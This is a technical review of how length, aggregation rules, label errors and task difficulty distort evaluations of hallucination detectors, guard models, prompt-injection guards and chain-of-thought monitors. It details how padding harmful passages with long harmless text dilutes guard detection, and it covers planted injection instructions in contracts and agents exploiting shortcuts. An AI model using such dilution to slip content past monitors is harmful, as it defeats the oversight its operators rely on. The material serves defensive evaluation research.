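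Refusals may explain some of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* put refusals in a separate category, which the experimenters counted as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a one-word answer, so a detector could easily identify it by length. Llama with five examples refused 924 of 4,150 questions on one dataset. But Mistral with five examples refused only 11 of 3,842 on another, where length still had an AUROC of 0.729, its best result under the judge.

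Wrong answers may simply be longer. Human labels, which do not depend on word overlap, can also correlate with length. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores with a count of tokens. In one of their datasets, RAGTruth, people marked every passage in a response that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, the token count had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores. The share of responses with at least one marked passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, however, the token count's AUROC averaged 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance.

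A longer response has more places to go wrong, so these labels can depend on length even when the grading is correct. A later section discusses whether a detector should be allowed to use that relationship.

The same study suggests that the task matters a great deal. Agnimo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on three other tasks. The token count had an AUROC for Llama-2-13B of 0.50 on long factual articles, 0.59 on short factual answers with refusals removed, and 0.87 on questions about things that do not exist, where the right response is to say so. Because the AUROC varied this much for one model, two studies with different prompts and different treatment of refusals could easily reach different conclusions about length.

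### Labels from keyword matching

In medical image interpretation, answer length looks almost sufficient by itself to predict hallucinations. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six vision-language models three tasks for each of 856 chest X-rays: write an open-ended description, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. This produced 15,408 answers. A logistic regression on answer length, the model's stated confidence, the type of task and the complexity of the case predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.858. With length as its only input, it reached 0.843.

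The 0.843 is hard to reconcile with the paper's AUROC of 0.782 for raw length over all models. A logistic regression on one variable preserves the order of that variable or exactly reverses it, so the two values should be nearly equal if they were computed on the same answers. Wang and Li do not explain the gap. The regressions may have used only answers in which the model stated its confidence in a readable form.

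Much of the length effect came from pooling the three kinds of question. The yes-or-no answers averaged 299 characters, and the five models that write free text hallucinated in 21% to 65% of them. The answers with possible diagnoses averaged 1,876 characters, and the same models hallucinated in more than 96% of them. Within each kind of question, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Length had some predictive value on two of the three tasks, but the headline figures overstate it.

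Errors in the labels could contribute to what remains. Software searched each answer for keywords covering 12 findings, allowed for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with labels extracted from the radiologist's report. A long answer mentions more findings, so the software has more chances to report a mismatch. A list of possible diagnoses is especially risky, because a model can reasonably name a condition that the patient does not have, and the software may count it as fabricated.

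Wang and Li checked the software against 250 human annotations and found an F1 of 0.959, so the labels are mostly right. But the score doesn't show whether the mistakes are spread unevenly between long and short answers, as they are in the 200-answer example above.

### Length bias in LLM judges

Replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge removes a large, well-understood bias but introduces the judge's own biases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a judge's length bias as its accuracy when the better of two answers is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A positive value means the judge is biased towards longer answers.

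Most tests of this kind ask a judge which of two responses is better, and most find that judges tend to prefer the longer one. People often prefer longer responses too, so the useful figure is the difference between judges and people. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogues, LLM judges had a length preference of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found a positive relationship between judges' scores and length, in a regression that accounted for human scores.

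The length bias differs greatly between judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B favoured them 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a comparison a tie, quality gave the judge little reason to choose either response. In the ties where the judge still chose one, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, with a range from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

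Other results point to little or no length bias. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between a judge's score and the length of the answer was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models, but the judge did not score them higher for their length. These weak correlations make a large bias less likely on that task, but they do not rule out bias, since a judge's preference for length could offset a real tendency for longer answers to be worse.

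Preference tests probably overstate the length bias of a judge that labels hallucinations, because checking an answer against a short reference leaves less room for taste than choosing the better response. But a judge can also miss errors in long outputs. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites a 2025 finding by Domhan and Zhu that LLM evaluators of translations marked fewer errors when the input was longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured the accuracy of four recent judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, including one where the judge had to decide whether a single output was correct. On another it peaked at moderate lengths, and on a set of writing tasks some judges did better on longer outputs.

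Both kinds of failure would distort a hallucination test in the opposite direction from ROUGE. A judge that scores long answers too generously, or misses their errors, labels some long hallucinations as correct, which lowers the measured AUROC of any detector whose score rises with length. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, had the strongest preference for length of any judge in *PRIMEAPE*. If some of that preference carries over to checking facts, the AUROC of 0.634 for length on Mistral's answers, measured with GPT-4o-mini's labels, is too low, just as the 0.934 measured with ROUGE's labels is too high.

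Using a second judge is only a partial check. Agnimo and colleagues repeated their judge-labelled tests with a Qwen model in place of Llama. The two judges largely agreed on the shorter tasks. On long articles, Qwen found fewer hallucinations, but the comparison between uncertainty scores barely changed. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, but two judges with the same length bias would also produce similar results.

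## How a classifier turns a long input into one score

A classifier's score can depend on length even when researchers have carefully matched the texts and checked the labels. Many classifiers score a long text in parts, either single tokens or chunks of a few hundred tokens, and combine the results by a fixed rule. The operator then compares the combined score with one threshold, regardless of the text's length. Much of the resulting length effect comes from the arithmetic of the combining rule, so it differs from rule to rule.

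### Sums, means and maxima

Suppose a classifier gives every harmless chunk a score of 0.05 and every harmful chunk a score of 0.9. The table shows the combined scores for texts with no harmful chunk and for texts with exactly one.

| Rule | No harmful chunk, 2 chunks | No harmful chunk, 100 chunks | One harmful chunk, 2 chunks | One harmful chunk, 100 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 5.85 |
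| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.0585 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A sum of positive scores grows with every chunk, so the harmless 100-chunk text scores far higher than the half-harmful two-chunk text. If chunk scores can be negative, as log-odds can, harmless padding can instead lower the total and hide the harm.

Dividing by the number of chunks removes the drift for harmless texts, but it dilutes the score of a single harmful chunk. With *n* chunks the mean is 0.05 + 0.85/*n*, so a threshold of 0.1 catches the harmful chunk only in texts of fewer than 17 chunks. Lowering the threshold for longer texts recovers only part of the loss. If chunk scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of *n* chunks has a standard deviation of 0.1/√*n*. The mean scores of harmful and harmless texts then differ by 8.5/√*n* standard deviations, which shrinks as *n*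 grows. The formula AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2) gives an AUROC of 0.73 among texts of 100 chunks and 0.58 among texts of 1,000, even though the classifier separates single chunks almost perfectly.

The maximum keeps its 0.90 at any length. Its weakness comes from noise, which the table leaves out. If each harmless chunk has a chance *q* of scoring above the threshold, and the chunks are independent, a harmless text of *n* chunks triggers a false alarm with probability

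1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.001, the false-positive rate is 1.0% for 10 chunks, 9.5% for 100 and 63.2% for 1,000. Recall also rises with length. If the classifier catches a harmful chunk 90% of the time, it flags 96.3% of 1,000-chunk texts that contain one, because false alarms elsewhere in the text make up for some of the misses. Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% for 1,000-chunk texts would require a *q* of about 0.00001. An operator could also raise the threshold with length, which a later section covers.

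Independence is a strong assumption because chunks of one document share an author, a subject and a format, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same documents. In the extreme case, where either every chunk of a document triggers a false alarm or none does, the false-alarm rate per document stays at 0.1% for any length. Real documents usually fall between this extreme and full independence.

Taking the maximum can also make a classifier with no skill look accurate. Suppose a classifier scores chunks at random, and a test compares harmful texts of 100 chunks with harmless texts of 10. In each pair, the highest of the 110 scores is equally likely to fall on any chunk, so it belongs to the harmful text with probability 100/110, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. Taking the mean of the same random scores gives an AUROC of about 0.5, but averages vary more for short texts, so a high threshold flags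 mostly short texts.

### Windows, weighted averages and the last token

Probe designers have tried several compromises between the mean and the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested one that averages token scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, one token at 0.9 among tokens at 0.05 raises the window's average to only 0.135, while ten consecutive harmful tokens at 0.9 give a score of 0.9 in a text of any length. A longer text still has more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm, but each false alarm now requires a high average across a whole window.

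An exponential moving average (EMA) works similarly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged a running score with each new token's score, then took the highest value the running score reached. A single token scoring 1 among zeros produces 0.5, and four in a row produce 0.94. They adopted this rule because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the mean. On prompts seeking help with biological weapons, their probe that used the mean did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The EMA probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

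An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a relevance score for each token and divides by the total, so they always add up to 1. Learned weights delay dilution as texts get longer, but don't prevent it. If one harmful token has a relevance score 10 higher than every other token, it gets 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 69% in one of 10,000 and 2.4% in one of 900,000. Training on short texts doesn't require the probe to learn a larger gap.

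Last-token probes use only the activation at the end of the input. They do no explicit averaging, but they depend on the monitored model to carry evidence of harm forward to that position. *Before the Last Token* (2026) finds that in jailbreaks these probes missed, earlier tokens often showed evidence of harm that had faded by the end. Taking the maximum over all positions was too noisy to be useful. The paper instead fits one statistical model to activation sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless ones, then scores an input by the log-likelihood ratio between the two, divided by the number of tokens. On a Llama model, this method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed.

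Guard models that process a whole text and then output "safe" or "unsafe" are much like last-token probes, because they produce the verdict from the activations at the final position. Dilution can therefore affect them even though their designers never chose an averaging rule.

### Prompt-injection guards on contracts

Prompt-injection guards flag text that tries to give instructions to an AI system processing a document. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven of them on legal contracts. They split each contract into chunks, mostly of 512 tokens, and flagged the contract if its highest-scoring chunk scored above 0.5 (the maximum rule). The median contract in their private collection had 13 chunks and the longest had 358. If each chunk independently had a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly flagging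 the whole contract would be 1.3% for the median contract and 30.1% for the longest.

The guards' actual false-positive rates on the private collection ranged from 0% to 92.4%, and two guards flagged all 510 contracts in the public CUAD collection. The number of chunks explains only part of these results. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 6.1% of the CUAD contracts and 17.4% of the private ones, even though the CUAD contracts have more chunks on average (21.0 against 14.7).

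To study length within a single window, Heimann and colleagues chose 300 starting points (anchors) in the middle of private contracts. From each anchor they took nested prefixes of 24 different lengths, the shortest only two tokens long. Each longer prefix contains all the shorter ones, so the comparison at an anchor never switches to an unrelated passage. These were ordinary contracts with no planted attack, and the flag rates showed three patterns of failure:

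- For guards such as deepset and DistilBERT, the flag rate climbed to its ceiling by 16 to 24 tokens, before the end of a typical sentence.
- Prompt Guard 1 flagged short fragments much more often than longer ones. Its flag rate fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens.
- TestSavant's flag rate was roughly the same at every length, so its many false alarms on contracts do not come from the size of the window.

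Most of the other guards flagged almost nothing at any length. Larger chunks would not help a guard that flags nearly everything by 24 tokens. Prompt Guard 1 could raise false alarms on a short leftover piece at the end of a document. Heimann and colleagues avoided such pieces by splitting the text of the last two chunks evenly between them whenever the final chunk would have been shorter than half a window. The experiment does not completely isolate length, because adding tokens also adds content. However, averaging over 300 anchors makes it unlikely that a few unusual clauses caused the patterns.

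In a second experiment, Heimann and colleagues measured dilution inside a chunk by scoring each planted instruction alone and then inside contracts that the guard did not otherwise flag. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four instructions written like ordinary prompt injections when they were scored alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. Prompt Guard 2-86M flagged two of the four alone and 90% of the contracts containing those two. Splitting a document into chunks therefore does not remove dilution if a 512-token chunk is long enough to make a guard miss one sentence.

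Taking the maximum also means that inserting a harmful sentence can raise a document's score only if the affected chunk scores higher than every other chunk. Heimann and colleagues put 14 passages (twelve attacks and two harmless controls) into each of 60 CUAD contracts. For the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, the choice of contract accounted for 95.5% of the variation in scores and the choice of passage for 0.1%. For five of the eleven guards, including Prompt Guard 1, the passage mattered more. Heimann and colleagues infer that flag rates vary with a document's length and structure, but the variance figures are not enough to determine which of a contract's properties is responsible.

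### Harmful passages in long harmless texts

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a larger test of dilution on guard models in *LongGuard*. They took labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with passages from English Wikipedia to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They first screened the passages with several guards and discarded any that even one guard classified as unsafe. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting.

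Average recall on the harmful texts fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest lengths. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 41.5% to zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell least, from 83.7% to 68.9%. Recall for three of the guards rose slightly again at the longest lengths, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. The share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed hardly changed on average.

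Some of the failures were formatting errors. Four guards gave unreadable outputs on 6.5% to 39.7% of the longest texts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong answers for both attacks and harmless texts. An operator who blocked every text with an unreadable verdict would miss fewer attacks but would also block harmless texts.

Adding Wikipedia passages to a harmful text lengthens it and dilutes the harmful content. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set by repeating each harmful text until it reached the target length. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5% on this set and from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia padding. Dilution therefore seems to matter much more than length itself. The 17.9-point fall is only a rough estimate of the effect of length, because repetition gives the classifier hundreds of chances to detect the harmful request and is unusual in real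 text.

The guards' attention patterns fit this explanation. In six guards, Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention that went from the position producing the verdict to the harmful passage. That share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, and the guards favored "unsafe" over "safe" by a smaller margin. When the researchers hid everything but the harmful passage in texts of roughly 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only the same amount of Wikipedia text visible, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts. Some of the correct flags on long texts may therefore not result from detecting the harmful passage.

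In long prompts, the guards also caught harmful passages more often at the beginning or end than in the middle. The gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at about 16,000. A benchmark that always puts the harmful request last could overstate recall for attacks that place it in the middle.

Chunking reduces dilution but gives longer texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. When Chen and colleagues split texts into 64-word chunks and flagged a text if any chunk looked unsafe, the average false-positive rate was 21.8% for texts of four chunks and 75.5% for texts of 512 chunks. If chunks were independent and equally likely to be flagged, the first figure would imply a false-alarm chance of about 6% per chunk, and almost every 512-chunk text would be flagged. The slower growth is unsurprising because the added Wikipedia text had already passed a safety filter, false alarms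 tend to cluster, and the figures average six guards with different error rates. Using 512-word chunks instead reduced the rate for the longest texts to 34.9%.

Chen and colleagues' preferred version of chunking sets the chunk size by the length of the text. It raised average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. The extra false positives lowered F1 only slightly because about 58% of the texts in the benchmark are harmful, but they would matter far more in live traffic.

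### How probe developers choose a rule

Many probe studies try several rules and keep the one that does best on validation data. McKenzie and colleagues chose an attention probe because it had the highest average AUROC on their development datasets. Attention and the plain mean both did well, while the last token did consistently poorly. They explain that whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm, often depends on the whole conversation. But a short passage alone can make a request for help with a cyberattack dangerous, which favours rules closer to the maximum.

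The length of the validation texts also affects the choice of rule. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares the mean, the last token, the highest average over 16-token windows and learned attention, but caps inputs at 1,536 tokens. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) chooses between the mean and the last token separately for each layer during model selection. A rule chosen this way may not suit texts longer than those used to choose it.

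In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set all of the thresholds without long inputs, then tested the probes on prompts padded with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Both classes included long prompts, so length alone did not determine the label.

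| Rule | Short harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| EMA, then maximum | 1.01% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
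| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The six probes look similar on short prompts, but on long prompts one misses nearly every attack and another flags most of the harmless prompts. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because Kramár and colleagues train an EMA probe exactly as they train a mean probe and change the rule for combining token scores only when they use the trained probe. The other probes also differ in how they process each token before combining the scores.

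The probe with 20 maxima finds the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned scoring directions and adds those scores. A similar probe with the default number of directions flagged only 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. Results for some probes that used maxima varied widely between training runs, so the 82.14% is not a reliable estimate for the rule in general. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results it raised none on the harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.

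They selected the probe that takes the maximum over attention-weighted windows of ten tokens. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much to train. The attention probe was weak only when text length changed between training and testing. It was among the best probes on public datasets where training and test texts came from the same distribution.

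### What short tests can establish

A test on short texts can rule out a bad classifier. If a guard flags almost any contract text by the 24th token, it will be useless on whole contracts under the any-chunk rule. Such a test can also give an upper limit on the false-positive rate under the maximum rule. If the classifier scores each chunk separately and the chunks resemble those in the test, the false-positive rate for a text of *n* chunks is at most *n* times the average rate per chunk, whether or not the chunks are independent.

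That limit is useful only if the rate per chunk is very low, and measuring a very low rate takes a lot of data. For the limit to guarantee a false-positive rate below 1% on thousand-chunk texts, the rate per chunk must be below 0.00001. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on about 300,000 independent harmless chunks with no false alarms. A benchmark of a few thousand short prompts cannot distinguish a rate of 0.00001 from one ten times as high.

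If a classifier takes a mean over the text, tests on short texts can predict dilution, provided the developer knows how much of a long text is likely to be harmful. Such tests are much less informative about attention probes, last-token probes and guard models that process the whole text at once, because the score given to a harmful passage depends on the surrounding text. The developer has to test these classifiers on harmful and harmless long texts, with the harmful passage in different positions and with padding typical of the traffic the classifier will handle. The type of padding affects how much recall falls. In Chen and colleagues' tests of six guards, recall fell by 41.3 percentage points with ordinary chatbot conversations as padding and by 34.7 points with computer code.

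## Task difficulty as a shared cause

Length and misbehaviour can rise together even when researchers have matched texts and checked labels, because a hard problem can make a model both write more and fail more often. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) adds that AI agents near the limit of their competence may exploit shortcuts, which developers want monitors to catch. A classifier that responds only to signs of difficulty can therefore look good at detecting errors or cheating.

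### How researchers measure difficulty

The simplest measure of task difficulty is the failure rate. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026), a study of coding agents, calculates it by dividing the number of agents that failed a task by the number that attempted it. The result depends on which agents attempted the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, reported solve rates rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026, so the same task can have a much lower failure rate among newer agents than among older ones.

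The ranking of tasks by difficulty is more stable across agents than their failure rates. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty rankings between groups drawn from 125 agent configurations that had attempted all 500 tasks. The correlation was 0.921 between halves split by submission date and 0.894 between halves split by overall performance. It was lower between OpenAI and Anthropic models, at 0.808, but those groups had only 12 and 9 configurations. A difficulty ranking therefore transfers fairly well between coding agents, while a cut-off such as "60% of agents fail" does not.

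Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. This corrects for the fact that a task attempted only by strong models would otherwise look too easy. A common version is

P(success) = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the chance rises as ability increases. Krsteski and Meyer use the simplest version, which sets *a* to 1 for every task, so a model one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

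Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all probabilities unchanged. Krsteski and Meyer therefore centre the abilities of their 497 agents at zero, so a task's difficulty is relative to that group. They also warn that the fitted difficulty is only *apparent* difficulty. A task can get a high value because its environment is broken or its grader is too strict, or a low value because the agents already know it.

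In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter item response model to eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 AI models. Success here means giving the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, rather than solving a problem. A difficult item is therefore one on which few models give the rewarded response.

Human completion time is a third measure, which Krsteski and Meyer describe as a gold standard. It does not change when a new model comes out, but it depends on whom the researchers timed. A specialist may need an hour for a task that takes a newcomer a week. Completion time can also poorly predict how hard a task is for a model. A long calculation takes a person much longer than a short one, but the two may be equally easy for a model with a calculator.

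### The mix of easy and hard cases

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. On a test set with 90% easy cases, its recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. On an even mix, the same monitor has a recall of 67.5%.

The mix of easy and hard cases can also change which monitor looks better. A second monitor that catches 85% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones has a recall of 83.5% on the first mix and 77.5% on the second. It has higher recall than the first monitor only when more than a quarter of the cases are hard. A developer choosing between them needs to know the mix in deployment, or at least the recall on each kind of case.

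"Hard" here means hard for the monitor, which is not always the same as hard for the agent. A task that is hard for the agent is likely to be hard for the monitor too if the monitor must solve it to notice that the agent's solution is wrong. But the same task can be easy for the monitor if the agent cheats in an obvious way.

AUROC depends on the mix of difficulties within each class and on the mix of agents, but not on the ratio of harmful to harmless examples. Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated this with 415,470 outcomes from 17 agent benchmarks, using the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty to predict which attempts would succeed. With the fitted difficulties, the AUROC was 0.937. When they gave every task the same difficulty, it was still 0.715, because successful attempts came more often from able agents. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC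 to 0.806, although these averages cannot distinguish two tasks in the same benchmark.

Testing a monitor on pooled runs from strong and weak agents creates the same problem. If the weak agents produce most of the bad runs, the monitor can do well by recognising which agent produced each run.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Chain-of-thought monitors judge a model by its written reasoning, so they depend on that reasoning being faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test of faithfulness changes a step in the reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes as it should. Answers that change correctly are called compliant, and faithfulness is measured as the share of answers that are compliant.

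Researchers sometimes restrict analyses of reasoning to problems that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found such restrictions in several of the 18 papers they reviewed, although those papers do not all measure the same property. The restriction inflates the estimate if easy problems produce both more correct answers and more compliance. The size of the bias is

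bias = Cov(η(D), π(D)) / P(correct)

D is the difficulty of a randomly drawn problem. π(D) is the probability that the model answers a problem of that difficulty correctly, and η(D) is the probability that it complies after the edit. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when π(D) and η(D) tend to be high for the same problems. The formula assumes that among problems of equal difficulty, correctness and compliance are independent.

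A problem of difficulty D passes the filter with probability π(D), so average compliance among those that pass is E[η(D)π(D)] / E[π(D)], where E is the average over all problems. Subtracting the true average, E[η(D)], gives the formula, because E[π(D)] is P(correct).

In the following example, half of the problems are easy and half are hard.

| Problems | Share of all problems | Accuracy π | Compliance η | Share of correct answers |
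|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Hard | 50% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% |

True average compliance is 0.60, but among correct answers it is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. The formula gives the same difference, since the covariance is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.06, and dividing it by the overall accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.10. The filter can also reverse a ranking. A second model that complies 65% of the time on every problem is more faithful on average than the first, but it scores lower after filtering (0.65 against 0.70).

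Testing a monitor only on successful attacks can overstate its recall on all attempts. This happens when an easy setting makes an attack both more likely to succeed and easier to spot. An operator who cares only about successful attacks may want the higher figure, but it is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would catch a failed attempt.

Pan and Pan tested models on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. GLM-5.3's measured faithfulness was 50.7% on all 1,000 problems and 58.1% on the ones it answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 2.4 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 1.6 for GLM-5.2. The confidence intervals for the last two gaps include zero.

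To estimate how much of the gap came from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations an experimenter could edit. This grouping splits the covariance between correctness and compliance exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3 and 21.9% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, although the interval for the second figure includes zero. Pan and Pan treat these shares as descriptive because they did not vary difficulty while holding everything else fixed.

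The groups do not account for the whole gap, so either the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, the formula's assumption is false, or both. The number of operations is certainly an imperfect measure. GLM-5.3's accuracy falls steadily from 75% with one editable operation to 30% with eleven, but its compliance falls from 92% with one to 38% with three, then is higher again at 55% with eleven.

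The experiment's measure of compliance also makes a gap very likely. The model received the edited problem as a new prompt, with one intermediate value supplied, rather than continuing from an edited copy of its own reasoning. It counted as compliant if it gave the right answer. Compliance is therefore close to accuracy on a second, slightly shorter arithmetic problem, which very likely correlates with accuracy on the first. Supplying a value helps most when there are few steps, and the 115 problems with one editable operation contribute about two-thirds of the covariance between groups. The experiment is good evidence that filtering on correctness changes a score, but weaker evidence about how much this filtering inflates other measures of faithfulness.

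Keeping only correct answers can also mislead for a reason other than difficulty. If a model can reach a right answer either through its written reasoning or through a hidden shortcut, correct answers without a shortcut are more likely to have come from the reasoning. Filtering can thus create a correlation between two routes that were independent before. Pan and Pan work out this effect too, but could not test it because they detected no shortcuts in their main runs. To address both this effect and difficulty, they recommend scoring every problem, including those the model got wrong, whenever the right answer to the edited version is known.

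### Length as a trace of difficulty

When harder problems lead to both longer answers and more failures, length alone can predict failure, much as it predicted harm in the 200-text example. A detector that flags long answers may then only be separating hard problems from easy ones. Calculating AUROC within groups of similar difficulty, which a later section covers, would reveal this.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested output length and other signals as predictors of correctness on 74,944 answers from eight open-weight models. The answers came from three sets of open-ended mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Shorter outputs were more likely to be correct. Depending on the model and benchmark, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on the open-ended problems and 0.521 to 0.798 on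 the multiple-choice questions.

The grader compared final answers with an exact reference, so it generally did not penalise long explanations as ROUGE does. However, it marked a multiple-choice response wrong when it could not match the response to any of the options, and such responses tended to be long. This slightly inflates the multiple-choice figures, particularly for the Gemma models, and so makes the difference between the two formats look smaller than it is.

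Other signals can also be proxies for length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The count predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.807. Longer answers have more room for such words, so this result is not necessarily evidence that the model expresses doubt when it is about to be wrong. When Althoubi residualised the count on output length, subtracting the part that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611.

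The fall to 0.474 means that the residual predicted correctness no better than chance on this set, but hedging may still be related to doubt. If hard problems cause both hedging and longer answers, subtracting what length predicts also removes the part of hedging that reflects difficulty. The raw hedge count might still help a developer decide which answers to double-check, but a token count would probably be as useful.

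Althoubi suggests that how well length predicts correctness depends more on the answer format than on whether a model was trained to reason. He reports that Devic and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that training a model to reason makes length informative. His own results on MATH-500 do not fit that conclusion. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the other four, and the highest was for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. He suggests that length predicts correctness better on MATH-500 because the length of an open-ended solution follows the difficulty of the problem over a wide range, whereas lengths vary little on the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used.

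This is plausible, but the two formats differ in other ways, including subject. Guessing also limits how well any signal can do on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses among the options on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its accuracy is *A* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. Even a perfect signal of whether the model knows the answer cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

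*K*/*A* + ½ × (1 − *K*)*c*/*A*

A perfect signal always ranks answers that the model knew above wrong answers, but it ranks lucky guesses above wrong answers only half of the time, which puts a ceiling on its AUROC. Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. This implies that it knew 18% of the answers and that the ceiling is 0.735. An AUROC of 0.70 would be mediocre on open-ended problems but is close to the maximum here. The ceiling falls as the questions get harder, so difficulty affects both the highest AUROC a detector can reach and the AUROC it does reach.

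The length of a task description is a much weaker guide to difficulty than the length of the answer. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, the amount of text describing the task and its environment had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with difficulty within a benchmark. Matching prompts by length therefore does little to match them by difficulty. The link between long answers and errors also does not establish that shortening an answer would make it more accurate.

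### Capability and correlations between benchmarks

A similar problem arises when researchers compare whole models instead of single answers. If models that score well on one safety benchmark also score well on another, both benchmarks may measure safety, or general capability may raise both scores. If capability correlates at 0.8 with the first score and 0.7 with the second, and nothing else links the two scores, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

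Partial correlation estimates what is left after removing the part that capability explains. For two scores *x* and *y* and a measure of capability *g*, it is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

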